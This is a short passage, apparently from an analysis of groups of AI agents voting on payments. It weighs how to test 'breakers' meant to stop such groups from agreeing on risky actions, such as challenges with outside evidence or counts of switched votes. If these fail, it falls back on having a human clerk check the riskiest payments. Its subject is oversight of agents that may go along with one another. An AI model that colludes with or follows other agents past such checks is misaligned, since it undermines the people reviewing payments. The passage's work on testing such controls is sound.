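One failed test would not rule out such breakers, because a challenge with outside evidence could work even if a count of switched votes did not. But if several such measures performed no better than the simple rule, in both same-model and mixed groups and on more than one kind of action, companies would do better to have the clerk check the riskiest payments directly.
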